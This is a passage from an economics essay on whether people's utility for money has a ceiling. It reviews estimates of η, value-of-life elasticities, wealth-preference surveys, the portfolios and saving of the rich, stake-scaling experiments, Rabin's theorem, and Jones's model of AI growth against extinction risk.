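Groom and Maddison pooled their own estimates with the British result from the wellbeing surveys and got 1.53, or 1.59 when they allowed for real differences between methods. Both confidence intervals exclude 1. Judging by their standard errors, the tax method receives about 85 per cent of the weight in the 1.53 figure. Without the main tax estimate the result is 1.60 and the interval still excludes 1, so the high average does not depend on the doubtful assumption about taxes. The methods broadly agreed, although the test for differences between them came close to significance (p = 0.076). Hypothetical questions have produced much less agreement. Groom and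 Maddison cite a 2009 survey whose median answers implied 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality and 8.8 for consumption over time.

Recent work still uses these older numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could change the economy, uses an η of about 1.5, partly because an earlier meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates found a US average that implies an η of about 1.7.

### What a constant η would imply

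Suppose η is constant and above 1, and set a person's present consumption at 1. Multiplying that consumption by k raises her utility by (1 − k^(1−η))/(η − 1). As k grows without limit, this gain approaches 1/(η − 1), so k-fold consumption delivers a share 1 − k^(1−η) of all the utility that more money could ever add. She would also refuse any bet with an even chance of cutting her consumption below 2^(−1/(η−1)) of its present level, however large the prize.

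| η | Source of the value | Share of all possible gain from tenfold consumption | Refuses any even-odds bet that risks falling below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | studies since 2000 | 21% | 0.1% of present consumption |
| 1.18 | low end of the 2023 interval | 34% | 2% |
| 1.26 | six wellbeing surveys | 45% | 7% |
| 1.53 | pooled British estimate | 70% | 27% |
| 1.61 | average of 158 studies | 75% | 32% |
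| 2.05 | high end of the 2023 interval | 91% | 52% |

At η = 1.61, a tenfold increase in consumption gives a person most of the benefit that any increase could. She would accept an even chance of losing half her consumption if winning raised it to 3.4 times its present level. If losing would leave her with 40 per cent of her present consumption, winning must raise it tenfold. At 35 per cent it must rise 42-fold, at 33 per cent more than 260-fold, and at 32 per cent no gain is enough.

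The result is very different at the low end of the interval, where η is 1.18. If she spends $50,000 a year, she would accept an even chance of having to live on $1,100 a year, provided the prize for winning was large enough. Few people would take that gamble, but their refusal would show only that marginal utility rises steeply near destitution. Utility could still have no ceiling if η is below 1 among the rich.

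### From ordinary incomes to enormous ones

Nearly all of these researchers assumed that η is constant and then estimated it. Their data come from ordinary savers, shoppers and taxpayers, so the ceiling comes from extrapolating the formula to amounts of money that almost none of them have. Suppose η is 1.61 up to $500,000 a year and exactly 1 beyond. For someone on $70,000, every doubling above $500,000 would then add 37 per cent as much utility as her first doubling to $140,000. Her utility would have no ceiling, but data from ordinary incomes would look the same.

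Even the researchers who arrived at an η of 1.61 don't apply it far from the middle of the income distribution. They wanted to weight the costs and benefits of public policies by how much a dollar matters to each household. At 1.61, a dollar counts about five times as much for a household on $44,250 as for one on $128,000, and they defend this ratio by noting that the poorer household can afford only about two-thirds of the cheapest adequate diet. Between $5,000 and $500,000, though, the weights differ by a factor of more than 1,600. To avoid controversy in their applied work, they never let a dollar count for less than half as much as it does at the median income. If this rule were a utility function, utility would grow linearly and without bound above roughly the 75th percentile of income. They don't claim that the rule describes anyone's utility, but it means they wouldn't extend their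 recommended η to the very rich.

There are also hints that η falls as people get richer. According to *GATE*, the earlier meta-analysis found that consumption responds more to interest rates in richer countries, with the response rising by about 0.13 for each doubling of income per head. The average response in America is 0.594. If the pattern continued, four more doublings would raise it to about 1.11, which corresponds to an η of 0.9. This projection deserves little trust, because it uses differences between countries to predict the effect of a sixteen-fold increase in American income. But the extrapolation that produces a ceiling on utility also goes beyond the data, and under this projection there is no ceiling.

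### What people pay for safety

Other evidence suggests that η is below 1 even at ordinary incomes. Economists measure what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a slightly smaller risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

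Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the Value per Statistical Life between Populations*, argues that η cannot be larger than the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 per cent. In a simple version of the model, the value is the utility a person would lose by dying, divided by her marginal utility of money. When her income rises by 1 per cent, her marginal utility falls by η per cent, which alone raises the value by η per cent. She also has a better life to lose, so the value must rise by more than η per cent.

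Many estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life are below 1. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 in the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. Using surveys that ask people what they would pay, Masterman and Viscusi found about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, report that US agencies typically assume 0.4 to 0.6. By Hammitt's argument, an elasticity of 0.6 means that η is below 0.6, and a person whose η stays below 0.6 has unbounded utility. Here too the upper limit on η appears to be lower for richer people, the reverse of what a ceiling on utility requires.

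The 2023 meta-analysis acknowledges this conflict but sets Hammitt's limit aside. It objects that his model reduces the psychology of death to a calculation about wealth, leaving out the emotions that the prospect of a fatal injury arouses, and that the model gives only a limit on η, not an estimate. The first objection has some force, because fear may have little to do with income. But the meta-analysis defends its own methods, which also depend on strong assumptions, by saying that economic analysis should take its standard models at face value, and Hammitt's model is one of those. The elasticity of 0.6 could also be wrong, since it comes largely from comparing different people, and those who accept dangerous work may differ from others in more than income. Until someone explains the conflict, the figure of 1.61 is much less secure than its confidence interval suggests.

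### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones shows how much can depend on η. He considers how long society should run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to isoelastic utility so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

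With logarithmic utility, the multiple rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, after 40 years and a cumulative extinction risk of 33 per cent. With η = 2, the multiple rises linearly with consumption, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should not start in either case. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

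In a second version, society faces the whole risk at once, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. If the reward is immediate infinite consumption, that risk is 1/(η(6η − 5)) under his assumptions. The rows below for η = 1.01, 2 and 3 are his, and the others come from applying his formulas to the estimates of η above.

| η | Largest acceptable risk for 10% growth | Largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
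|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.10 | 26% | 57% |
| 1.18 | 21% | 41% |
| 1.61 | 8% | 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% |

In Jones's model, if η is 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer values above 1. At η = 1.01 utility has a ceiling, but it is so high that the acceptable risk is still 93 per cent. Across the 2023 interval for η, the acceptable risk falls from 41 per cent to about 7 per cent, so the uncertainty within that interval matters a great deal even if η is constant and above 1. The model also fits the evidence on safety poorly. It implies that the income elasticity of the value of life is η plus about 0.17 at today's consumption, so η = 2 requires an elasticity of nearly 2.2, more than three times the American estimates.

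The ceiling in Jones's model limits the utility of consumption in a year of life, but not the value of having more years. If the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth rises from 5 to 29 per cent at η = 2, and from 2 to 27 per cent at η = 3. In an example without discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan, whatever the value of η. So even if utility for money is bounded, utility for lives may not be.

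## How much money do people want, and do the very rich act as if they had enough?

Almost all the estimates of η come from people on ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence on whether a billion dollars is worth much more to someone than ten million. Two other kinds of evidence involve very large sums directly. Psychologists have asked ordinary people how much money they would want, and economists have studied what very rich people do with their money.

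### Ideal wealth in 33 countries

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people across six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money it would include. They posed the question as a choice between hypothetical lotteries so that people wouldn't think about the long hours or crimes it might take to get rich. Every lottery had the same chance of winning, and only the prizes differed (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The eight prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold each time to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

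In 86 per cent of countries, most people chose a prize of $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent of people chose the top prize of $100 billion, and Bain and Bongiorno count these people as having unlimited wants. Younger people and city-dwellers chose the top prize more often, but gender and education made little difference.

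Taken literally, choosing $10 million implies more than bounded utility. The lotteries have equal odds of winning, so the choice shows only which prize a person prefers. Someone with η = 2 has bounded utility, but $100 billion would still give her slightly more utility than $10 million, so she would choose the $100 billion. A person with consistent preferences chooses $10 million only if the extra money is worth nothing to her or makes her life worse.

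People who chose $100 billion may still have bounded utility, because a person can always prefer more money to less even if their utility never rises above some limit. So the survey can't identify people whose utility is unbounded, though it can identify people who say they want no more money beyond a certain sum.

### Would they really turn down more?

A person who wanted exactly $10 million for herself could take the $100 billion and give the rest to her relatives or to hospitals. If she still prefers the smaller prize, she must see no good use for the rest or think that getting rid of it would be a burden. When Gallup asked people what they would do first with $1 million or with $100 million, the two main kinds of answer for both sums were paying household expenses and giving to others.

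A simpler explanation may be the wording of the question. Bain and Bongiorno asked how much money people wanted in their ideal lives, and they interpret the answers as the amount that would let people achieve those lives. Someone who hears the question as "how much would be enough?" may answer $10 million and still be glad to have more.

People may also have a poor sense of what the sums would buy. Quartz repeats the study's calculation that $1 million would give a 38-year-old who lives to 78 only $25,000 a year. Few people in a rich country would call that an ideal income, so anyone there who chose $1 million probably didn't divide it by the years they had left. Ten million dollars would give the same person $250,000 a year, and in Killingsworth's data wellbeing was still rising with income at $200,000.

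*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million and then declined until only a few people chose $1 billion, but many chose the top prize of $100 billion. Some people may have named a sum that would be enough, while others took the most on offer. Researchers could test this by raising the top prize to $100 trillion, since people who were taking the most on offer would then choose that instead.

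Some people may also dislike the idea of being that rich. The richest person in the world has to live with fame and many requests for money, and many people think nobody should own so much. The top prize was more popular in countries that accept inequality more readily, which fits this explanation, but China is one of those countries and had the lowest share of people choosing it. A distaste for great wealth would be a real preference about one's position in society, but it wouldn't show that the things money buys stop being valuable.

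Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, also reanalysed a survey that asked 11,865 Americans over 16 years which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. About a third already had everything on the list that they wanted, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. Easterlin had used parts of the same data to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes.

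In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain complains that reviewers dismissed the reanalysis because ten goods can't cover everything people might want, though nobody had held this against Easterlin. The complaint is fair, but the reviewers' objection still stands. A list of ten goods has a maximum, just as a wellbeing scale does, and a person can own all ten and still want more. In answer to broader questions in the same survey, which avoid this problem, only about half of people said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so how much people say they want seems to depend partly on when they live.

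### How a ceiling could make the rich cautious

Investors reveal their attitude to risk when they divide their money between safe assets and shares. In a standard model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the proportion of wealth that an investor puts into shares is

(expected return on shares − return on the safe asset) / (η × variance of the return on shares).

If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a standard deviation of 18 per cent, an investor puts 1.23/η of her wealth into them. She puts in 62 per cent if η = 2 and 31 per cent if η = 4. If η = 1, she puts in 123 per cent, borrowing the extra 23 per cent.

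If η is the same at every level of wealth, rich and poor investors hold the same proportion of their wealth in shares. But for utility to have both a floor and a ceiling, η must rise with wealth. Under the exponential form 1 − e^(−ax), for example, η is proportional to wealth, so an investor always keeps the same number of dollars in shares. If she has $62,000 in shares when she is worth $100,000, she still has $62,000 when she is worth $100 million, which is 0.06 per cent of her fortune. If η rose more slowly, the proportion would still fall, but more gradually.

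When rich people hold much of their wealth in shares, this is therefore evidence against rising risk aversion, but not against a ceiling on utility. An investor with η = 2 at every level of wealth has bounded utility, and she would hold 62 per cent of her wealth in shares even as a billionaire.

### What rich households hold

Wachter and Yogo's *Why Do Household Portfolio Shares Rise in Wealth?* uses a large US survey of household finances from 1989 to 2004 and considers only households that owned shares. The table below gives the results for households headed by someone aged 46 to 55, alongside the proportions their model generates. The last column applies Merton's formula to the actual proportions, using the returns above.

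| Net worth | Median share in risky assets | Share in Wachter and Yogo's model | η from Merton's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 19% | 19% | 6.5 |
| Second quarter | 22% | 25% | 5.6 |
| Third quarter | 30% | 31% | 4.1 |
| Top quarter | 51% | 39% | 2.4 |
| Top 5 per cent | 68% | 43% | 1.8 |

Richer households take more risk relative to their wealth, even among households with the same level of education. Rising risk aversion would imply the opposite. Yet even the top 5 per cent have an η of about 1.8 by this formula, and if η never fell much further, their utility would have an upper limit.

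The last column is a rough guide, because Merton's formula ignores future earnings and treats all risky assets as a broad basket of shares. Many rich people have much of their wealth in a single private business, which is usually much riskier. If the business's returns have a standard deviation of 40 per cent and its expected return is the same 4 points above the safe asset's, someone who puts 68 per cent of her wealth into it has an η of about 0.4, which implies no ceiling on utility. If its expected return were 15 points higher than the safe asset's, her η would be about 1.4.

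Wachter and Yogo explain the pattern by what people buy. Poorer households spend more of their budget on basic goods such as food at home and petrol, whose marginal utility falls quickly. Richer households spend more on luxuries such as restaurant meals and recreation, whose marginal utility falls slowly, so a loss hurts them less. By their formula, relative risk aversion is about 10 for a household that spends 58 per cent of its budget on basic goods and about 7 for one that spends 30 per cent. As a household gets richer, its relative risk aversion falls towards 5.4 but never below it, so utility in this model has a ceiling even though the rich are less cautious.

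The figure of 5.4 deserves little weight, though. Wachter and Yogo chose the model's level of risk aversion to match the median household, and the model's richest households take much less risk than real ones do.

### Do people change, or do different people get rich?

The table compares different households, and people who like risk may be more likely to become rich. To separate this from an effect of wealth itself, researchers follow the same households as their wealth changes. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, did this with Italian data and found that the share in risky assets hardly responded to changes in financial wealth, even among households whose incomes had changed a lot. This suggests that η is roughly constant for each household and that the differences between rich and poor have another cause.

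Wachter and Yogo argue that this kind of test can miss falling risk aversion. A steady salary is rather like a safe asset. If a household's investments grow but its salary doesn't, the salary becomes a smaller part of its total resources, and the household may move some money out of shares to compensate. When they simulated households whose risk aversion fell with wealth, a 10 per cent rise in wealth still lowered the risky share by 0.75 percentage points.

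Meeuwis (2020), in *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, dealt with this by measuring how millions of American retirement investors responded to both kinds of gain between 2006 and 2018. With constant risk aversion, the responses to rises in income and in investments should cancel out, but investors moved into shares when their incomes rose persistently and moved out only slightly when their investments did well. Meeuwis estimated from his model that a permanent 10 per cent rise in income lowers relative risk aversion by 1.7 per cent.

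At that rate, a person's income would have to grow about 47-fold to take η from 2 to 1, and about 7,700-fold to take it from 5 to 1. Meeuwis studied only investors in the middle 80 per cent of retirement wealth for their age, so projecting his estimate to billionaires is unreliable. But he followed the same people over time, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to selection.

Other evidence also points to falling risk aversion. Meeuwis describes a study of Swedish twins in which the share invested in risky assets rose strongly with financial wealth. Paravisini and Rappoport's *Risk Aversion and Wealth* found that investors on a lending platform became more risk averse after their homes lost value. Together, the studies suggest that relative risk aversion stays constant or falls as people get richer. They give little support to a bounded utility function in which relative risk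 aversion keeps rising with wealth, but they can't show whether η falls below 1 among the very rich.

### Saving more than anyone could spend

Very rich people also save much more than they need for their own future spending. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared American survey data from 1983 to 1995 with a model in which people save only to spend later. Even when he assumed that people cared about the distant future as much as the present, the richest households in the model had far less wealth than the richest 1 per cent of real households. The real households also didn't run down their wealth in old age.

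The very rich might behave this way even if more money were worth nothing to them. Carroll points out that if Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, earned 10 per cent a year, he would have to spend more than $10 million a day just to stop his fortune growing. A person who had all the money he wanted might let it grow because he had nothing to spend it on. He would also have no reason to invest it cautiously. Someone who had $40 billion but wanted only $1 billion could lose 97 per cent of his money and be no worse off.

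Continuing to work is better evidence that people want more money, because it takes effort. Carroll quotes a historian saying that Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, then kept working. But they may have done so because they enjoyed the work. The oil billionaire H. L. Hunt called money a way of keeping score, and thought a man with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was.

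Carroll concludes that the simplest explanation is that people value wealth itself, or something that comes with it, such as power or status. In his model, people get utility both from what they spend and from what they keep. He sets η at 2 for spending and 1 for wealth, and adds a constant so that poorer people save nothing. Someone with 10 units of lifetime resources then keeps 71 per cent of them, someone with 100 units keeps 90 per cent, and the share approaches 100 per cent as resources grow.

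In this model, the utility of spending has a ceiling but the utility of wealth is logarithmic and has none, so utility for money as a whole is unbounded. But Carroll chose those values because they make the equations easy to solve. The proportion saved approaches 100 per cent whenever η is lower for wealth than for spending, so if η were 1.5 for wealth, the rich would still save almost everything, but their utility would have a ceiling. The high saving of the rich therefore can't show whether their utility is bounded, even if Carroll is right that they value wealth for its own sake.

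### Which motives would remove the ceiling?

Carroll treats status, power and philanthropy as interchangeable because they all make people save in much the same way, but which of these motives people have matters to whether their utility for money is bounded.

If people want money for status and care only about their rank, their utility has a ceiling, as in the rank-based explanation of the Easterlin paradox. If they care about how many times richer they are than their rivals, there may be no ceiling, as long as the rivals don't keep up. Power probably has a practical limit whatever the shape of a person's utility function, because someone who controlled every company and government would have nothing left to control.

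A parent's utility from money can be bounded even if she cares about leaving money to her descendants. Suppose that she cares about each later generation half as much as the one before, and that no generation's utility from money can exceed 1. Even an infinitely rich family could give her no more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. Bequests would make her utility unbounded only if she cared about endless generations without discounting, or got utility from the size of the gift itself. Bequests also seem to explain little of the saving. Carroll reports that only 2 per cent of the richest 1 per cent named an inheritance as their most important reason to save. Hardly any rich elderly people without children said they spent more than their income, although he had few such people in his data.

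Philanthropy could make utility for money unbounded. If each extra million dollars saves the same number of lives, and a donor values each life as much as the last, her utility for money is linear. In practice the best opportunities would run out, and donors may care less about each further life. Carroll is rightly suspicious of rich people who say they are getting richer to give the money away, but Carnegie did give away over 90 per cent of his fortune. For a donor like him, whether utility for money is bounded depends largely on whether utility for lives is bounded.

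Selection affects who becomes rich rather than what money does for them, so the very rich could have unbounded utility for money even if most people's utility is bounded. Suppose 1,024 people each stake everything they own on a coin flip that triples their money if they win, and the winners keep betting everything for ten rounds. On average, one of them ends up with 59,049 times her original wealth and the rest have nothing. If utility is isoelastic, only someone with η below about 0.37 would accept these bets, and utility with η that low is unbounded. A study of only the richest people would include the winner but miss the 1,023 who lost and everyone who was too cautious to bet.

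## Do people grow more cautious as the stakes rise?

We can learn little about most people from the winner of ten all-or-nothing bets, because only people unusually willing to take risks would have played. Experimenters avoid this problem by offering everyone the same gambles and then raising the prizes. They mainly test whether relative risk aversion rises with the stakes, as it must if utility is bounded both below and above.

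### Ten choices between two gambles

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 students and staff at American universities a list of ten choices. Each row offers option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. In the first row A pays $1.17 more on average, so only someone who loves risk would choose B. In the last row B pays $3.85 for certain and A pays $2.00. The row where a person switches from A to B shows how much they will give up for safety.

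Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safe gamble, A, four times and then switches. If utility is isoelastic in the prize alone, six safe choices imply an η between 0.41 and 0.68, and seven imply an η between 0.68 and 0.97. Multiplying every prize by 20 would then leave the ranking of the gambles the same, so it shouldn't change anyone's choices. Holt and Laury tested this by multiplying the prizes by 20, 50 and 90, sometimes paying the winnings in cash and sometimes asking people to imagine them.

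| Scale | Largest prize | Safe choices, real money | Safe choices, imagined money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.85 | 5.2 | – |
| 20 | $77 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | $192.50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | $346.50 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

As the stakes rose, people became much more cautious when the money was real but hardly changed when it was imaginary. Among the 18 people who faced the largest prizes, six refused B whenever it carried any risk, even when it offered a 90 per cent chance of $346.50. When people returned to the small prizes at the end, they made about as many safe choices as at the start, so practice probably didn't cause the increase in caution.

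These choices rule out a constant η if utility depends on the prize alone. But even at the largest scale, the average of 7.2 safe choices corresponds to an η just below 1. If η stopped rising there, utility would be unbounded.

To fit all the scales at once, Holt and Laury used the function

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))) / a, with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029.

The function's relative risk aversion is 0.3 at $2, passes 1 at about $127 and reaches 1.8 at $346.50. It fits most of the choices closely, but it has a very low ceiling. Cox and Sadiraj (2008) point out in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small* that a person with this utility function would take a sure $77 over an even chance of any sum at all. A $1,000 prize would give her 99 per cent of all the utility that money could add. Nobody behaves like this, so the function describes choices over a few hundred dollars but can't be used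 for millions. The formula has a ceiling whenever *r* is below 1 and *a* is positive, and *a* has to be positive to fit the rise in caution.

### Stakes worth months of income

For most Americans, $346.50 is only a few days' pay. Researchers can offer much larger prizes relative to income by running experiments where incomes are low. Hans Binswanger did this in rural India with stakes of about a month's average income, and Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata paid up to three months' wages in Beijing. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues report in *Rationality on the rise* (2010) that relative risk aversion over gains increased significantly with stakes in both experiments, as it does among contestants on television game shows.

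Kachelmeier and Shehata asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble, and people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. This probably explains why their subjects showed almost no risk aversion at low stakes. The increase in caution is therefore better established than the level of caution at any one stake. Neither experiment shows whether people became more cautious because they cared less about each extra unit of money or because they gave less weight to the chance of winning it.

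Fehr-Duda and colleagues designed their own Beijing experiment to separate these two explanations. They recruited 153 students with an average disposable income of about 700 yuan a month and offered them gambles with prizes from 4 to 950 yuan, at probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. For each gamble, students chose between playing it and taking each of 20 sure amounts, which showed how much the gamble was worth to them. Each student received the outcome of one low-stakes and one high-stakes choice, picked at random.

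For gains, the students became more cautious at high stakes at every probability except 95 per cent. Fehr-Duda and colleagues then fitted a version of prospect theory to find out whether the value function or the probability weights had changed. The exponent of the value function was 0.47 for small prizes and 0.51 for large ones, well within the margin of error. The weights changed much more. They estimated that students treated a 5 per cent chance of a small prize like a 34 per cent chance, and a 5 per cent chance of a large one like a 25 per cent chance. The weight on an even chance fell from about 57 to 50 per cent.

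This alone can make η appear to rise. Suppose a person values money at its square root at all stakes, but gives an even chance a weight of 0.57 at low stakes and 0.50 at high stakes. She values an even chance of 100 yuan at about 32 yuan, and an even chance of 10,000 yuan at about 2,500. A researcher who assumes that she always gives an even chance a weight of 0.50 will estimate that η rose from 0.4 to 0.5, although her value function did not change.

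Fehr-Duda and colleagues used power functions with positive exponents, which have no upper limit, but they report the same result with more flexible functions, including the one Holt and Laury used. However, about 27 per cent of the students behaved almost as if they cared only about average payoffs, and rising stakes did not affect them. When the same gambles were presented as losses from an initial sum, caution did not rise consistently with stakes for anyone, which is hard to explain if people judge outcomes by their final wealth.

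Changing weights also undermine the test for a bound on utility, which assumes that a person gives a chance the same weight whatever the prize. If the weight keeps shrinking as the prize grows, she could refuse a gamble however large the prize, even if her value function has no ceiling. The largest prize in Beijing was worth only about $114, so we don't know whether weights keep falling at higher stakes. But rising caution in gambles isn't by itself evidence that the value of money levels off.

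### Rabin's theorem

In Holt and Laury's experiment, more than 80 per cent of people chose the safe option, A, in the fifth row when the prizes were 20 times larger. In that row, A offers an even chance of $40 or $32, and B an even chance of $77 or $2. A person with $20,000 who maximizes expected utility over her total wealth would need an η of about 100 to prefer A. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed more generally that, on the same assumption, refusing modest bets leads to absurd conclusions about large ones.

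In one of his examples, a person always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050, however rich or poor she is. Suppose that her marginal utility never rises as she gets richer, and let the utility of her last $1,000 be 1 unit. Because she refuses the bet, the next $1,050 must add less than 1 unit. The last $1,000 of that $1,050 provides at most 1,000/1,050 of its utility, or about 95 per cent. Once she has that money, she would refuse the bet again, so the following $1,050 must add less utility than that last $1,000 did. Each further $1,050 therefore adds at most about 95 per cent as much as the one before, and the total gain from any amount of money cannot exceed 1 + 0.952 + 0.907 + …, which is 21 units.

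Similarly, losing a second $1,000 lowers Dana's utility by at least as much as losing the first, and each further $2,000 lost lowers it by at least 5 per cent more than the $2,000 before. Losing $20,000 therefore lowers her utility by at least 2 × (1 + 1.05 + … + 1.05^9), or about 25 units. No gain can raise it by more than 21 units, so she must refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $20,000, however much she could win.

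If Dana's refusals reflect her utility for wealth, that utility has a ceiling, but one so low that almost nobody could have it. Many people risk more than $20,000 to start a business or buy a house, and few would turn down an even chance of billions. Rabin concluded that expected utility over wealth does not explain why people refuse small bets, and suggested theories such as prospect theory, in which people dislike losses relative to what they currently have.

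The theorem gives a ceiling only because Dana refuses the bet at every level of wealth, including levels she will never reach. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every wealth up to $300,000, Rabin's result implies that at $290,000 she would turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. That is still absurd, but she might accept if the prize were larger, because her marginal utility could stop falling above $300,000.

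### Does anyone always refuse?

Cox and Sadiraj object that Rabin never observed the behaviour his theorem assumes, which is that a person refuses the same small bet over a range of wealth levels. In one experiment with real money, only 10 per cent of MBA students accepted an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but each student made one choice at one level of wealth. Even if a thousand people with different wealth all refused, each could have a utility function that makes her refuse at her own wealth and still behave sensibly about large bets. Testing the assumption requires changing one person's wealth and offering her the bet again.

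They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't require people to evaluate their total wealth. Utility may depend on the prizes alone, or on prizes and wealth separately. If it depends on the prizes alone, someone who refuses a bet at one level of wealth will refuse it at every level, and Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow.

They propose varying the sum at stake within the laboratory. In a version run in Calcutta, people chose between a sure x rupees and an even chance of x − 20 or x + 30, for values of x from 100 to 6,000. The gamble's two outcomes differed by about a day's pay. An estimated 50 per cent of subjects (90 per cent interval, 29 to 70) refused the gamble at four or more successive values of x. Since x is part of the prize, this pattern implies absurd caution at large stakes even if utility depends only on the prizes and not on total wealth.

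Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, found the opposite in a larger sample. They gave 28 such choices, with sure amounts from $15 to $135, to 590 students in Atlanta. In one, a student could have $15 for sure or an even chance of $7 or $25. In another, the choice was $135 for sure or an even chance of $127 or $145. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell from 68 per cent at $15 to 33 per cent at $135, passing one half at about $60, so Rabin's premise was false for these students.

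This is consistent with Holt and Laury's result. They multiplied every prize, so the gambles became riskier in dollars as the sums grew. Harrison and colleagues kept the possible gains and losses the same and added money to both outcomes. As a person gets richer, she can become more willing to risk $10 but less willing to risk a fixed fraction of her money. The function Holt and Laury fitted has both properties.

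*Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* (Andersen, Cox and colleagues, 2016), however, reports a different result for adult Danes. The researchers offered 220 of them similar choices, such as the same gain of 180 kroner or loss of 160 from a base of 300 kroner ($45) and from a base of 2,700 ($406). Their caution did not fall significantly as the base rose, so the premise held over that range. But the researchers also matched a larger group of 442 subjects to official records of their personal wealth, which averaged about $463,000. The group behaved as if only about $3 of that wealth counted when choosing between gambles. In separate estimates for each person, 77 per cent counted less than 10 kroner of their wealth, and nobody counted all of it.

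This explains why people can refuse small bets without being absurdly cautious about large ones. They seem to judge a laboratory bet almost on its own, so their answers are evidence about how they value winnings of that size, but provide very little evidence about whether a person with $10 million would benefit from another $10 million.

### A dilemma for every theory of risk

Cox and Sadiraj argue that expected utility theory and its main rivals face the same problem when prizes have no limit. If the value of money is unbounded, they can construct a St Petersburg game like Menger's, which a person would choose over any certain sum. If it is bounded, then for any amount x there is a finite L such that the person would take x + L for sure over a gamble with equal chances of x and any other prize, however large. They call this second result implausible risk aversion. Both results also apply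 to versions of prospect theory that distort probabilities.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it sounds, because the choice it describes is implausible only for some values of L. If utility has a ceiling, a person prefers x + L for sure to an even chance of x or any larger sum, where x + L is the sum whose utility is halfway between the utility of x and the ceiling. With one commonly used exponential function, she prefers $32 for sure to an even chance of $22 or any larger sum, which is ridiculous. But if her utility follows the logarithm of wealth up to $1 billion and then stops rising, she would take a sure total of $10 million over an even chance of being left with $100,000 or owning any fortune, as many people would.

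Unbounded functions can also give implausible answers with ordinary prizes. An isoelastic function fitted to a later experiment by Holt and Laury has η = 0.76 and therefore no upper bound. Cox and Sadiraj calculate that a person with this function would prefer $4.30 for sure to an even chance of $77 or nothing. They recommend testing fitted functions with gambles that an experimenter can afford, since the first half of the dilemma involves games that no one could pay for.

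One such test uses a game that pays $4^n if a coin first lands heads on toss n, up to a limit of N tosses. If utility is the square root of the prize, each possible toss adds 1 unit of expected utility, and the game is worth (N + 1)² dollars. With ten tosses, the top prize is about $1 million and the game is worth $121. A person with this utility would turn down a sure $120 to play a game that pays $4 half the time and more than $120 only one time in eight. If most people would take the $120, then η = 0.5 is too low for prizes of this size. That result wouldn't show that utility has a ceiling, because η might be 0.9, and utility would still be unbounded.

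### What is a St Petersburg game worth?

The original St Petersburg game has the same weakness as evidence, because Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and Cramér's ceiling explain low offers equally well. With logarithmic utility, the game with prizes starting at $2 is worth $4 to a person who considers only the prizes. With a ceiling at 2^24 coins, about 17 million, Cramér's version with prizes starting at one coin is worth 13 coins.

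A person who values every coin equally would also pay only 13 coins if she thought the other player could not pay out more than 2^24. Cox and Sadiraj make a similar calculation for the game with prizes starting at $2. If the other player can pay at most about $34 million, the game is worth $26 on average. If the limit were all the wealth in the world, about $10^15, it would still be worth only about $51. So people who say they would pay $20 may value every dollar equally, with no ceiling on their utility.

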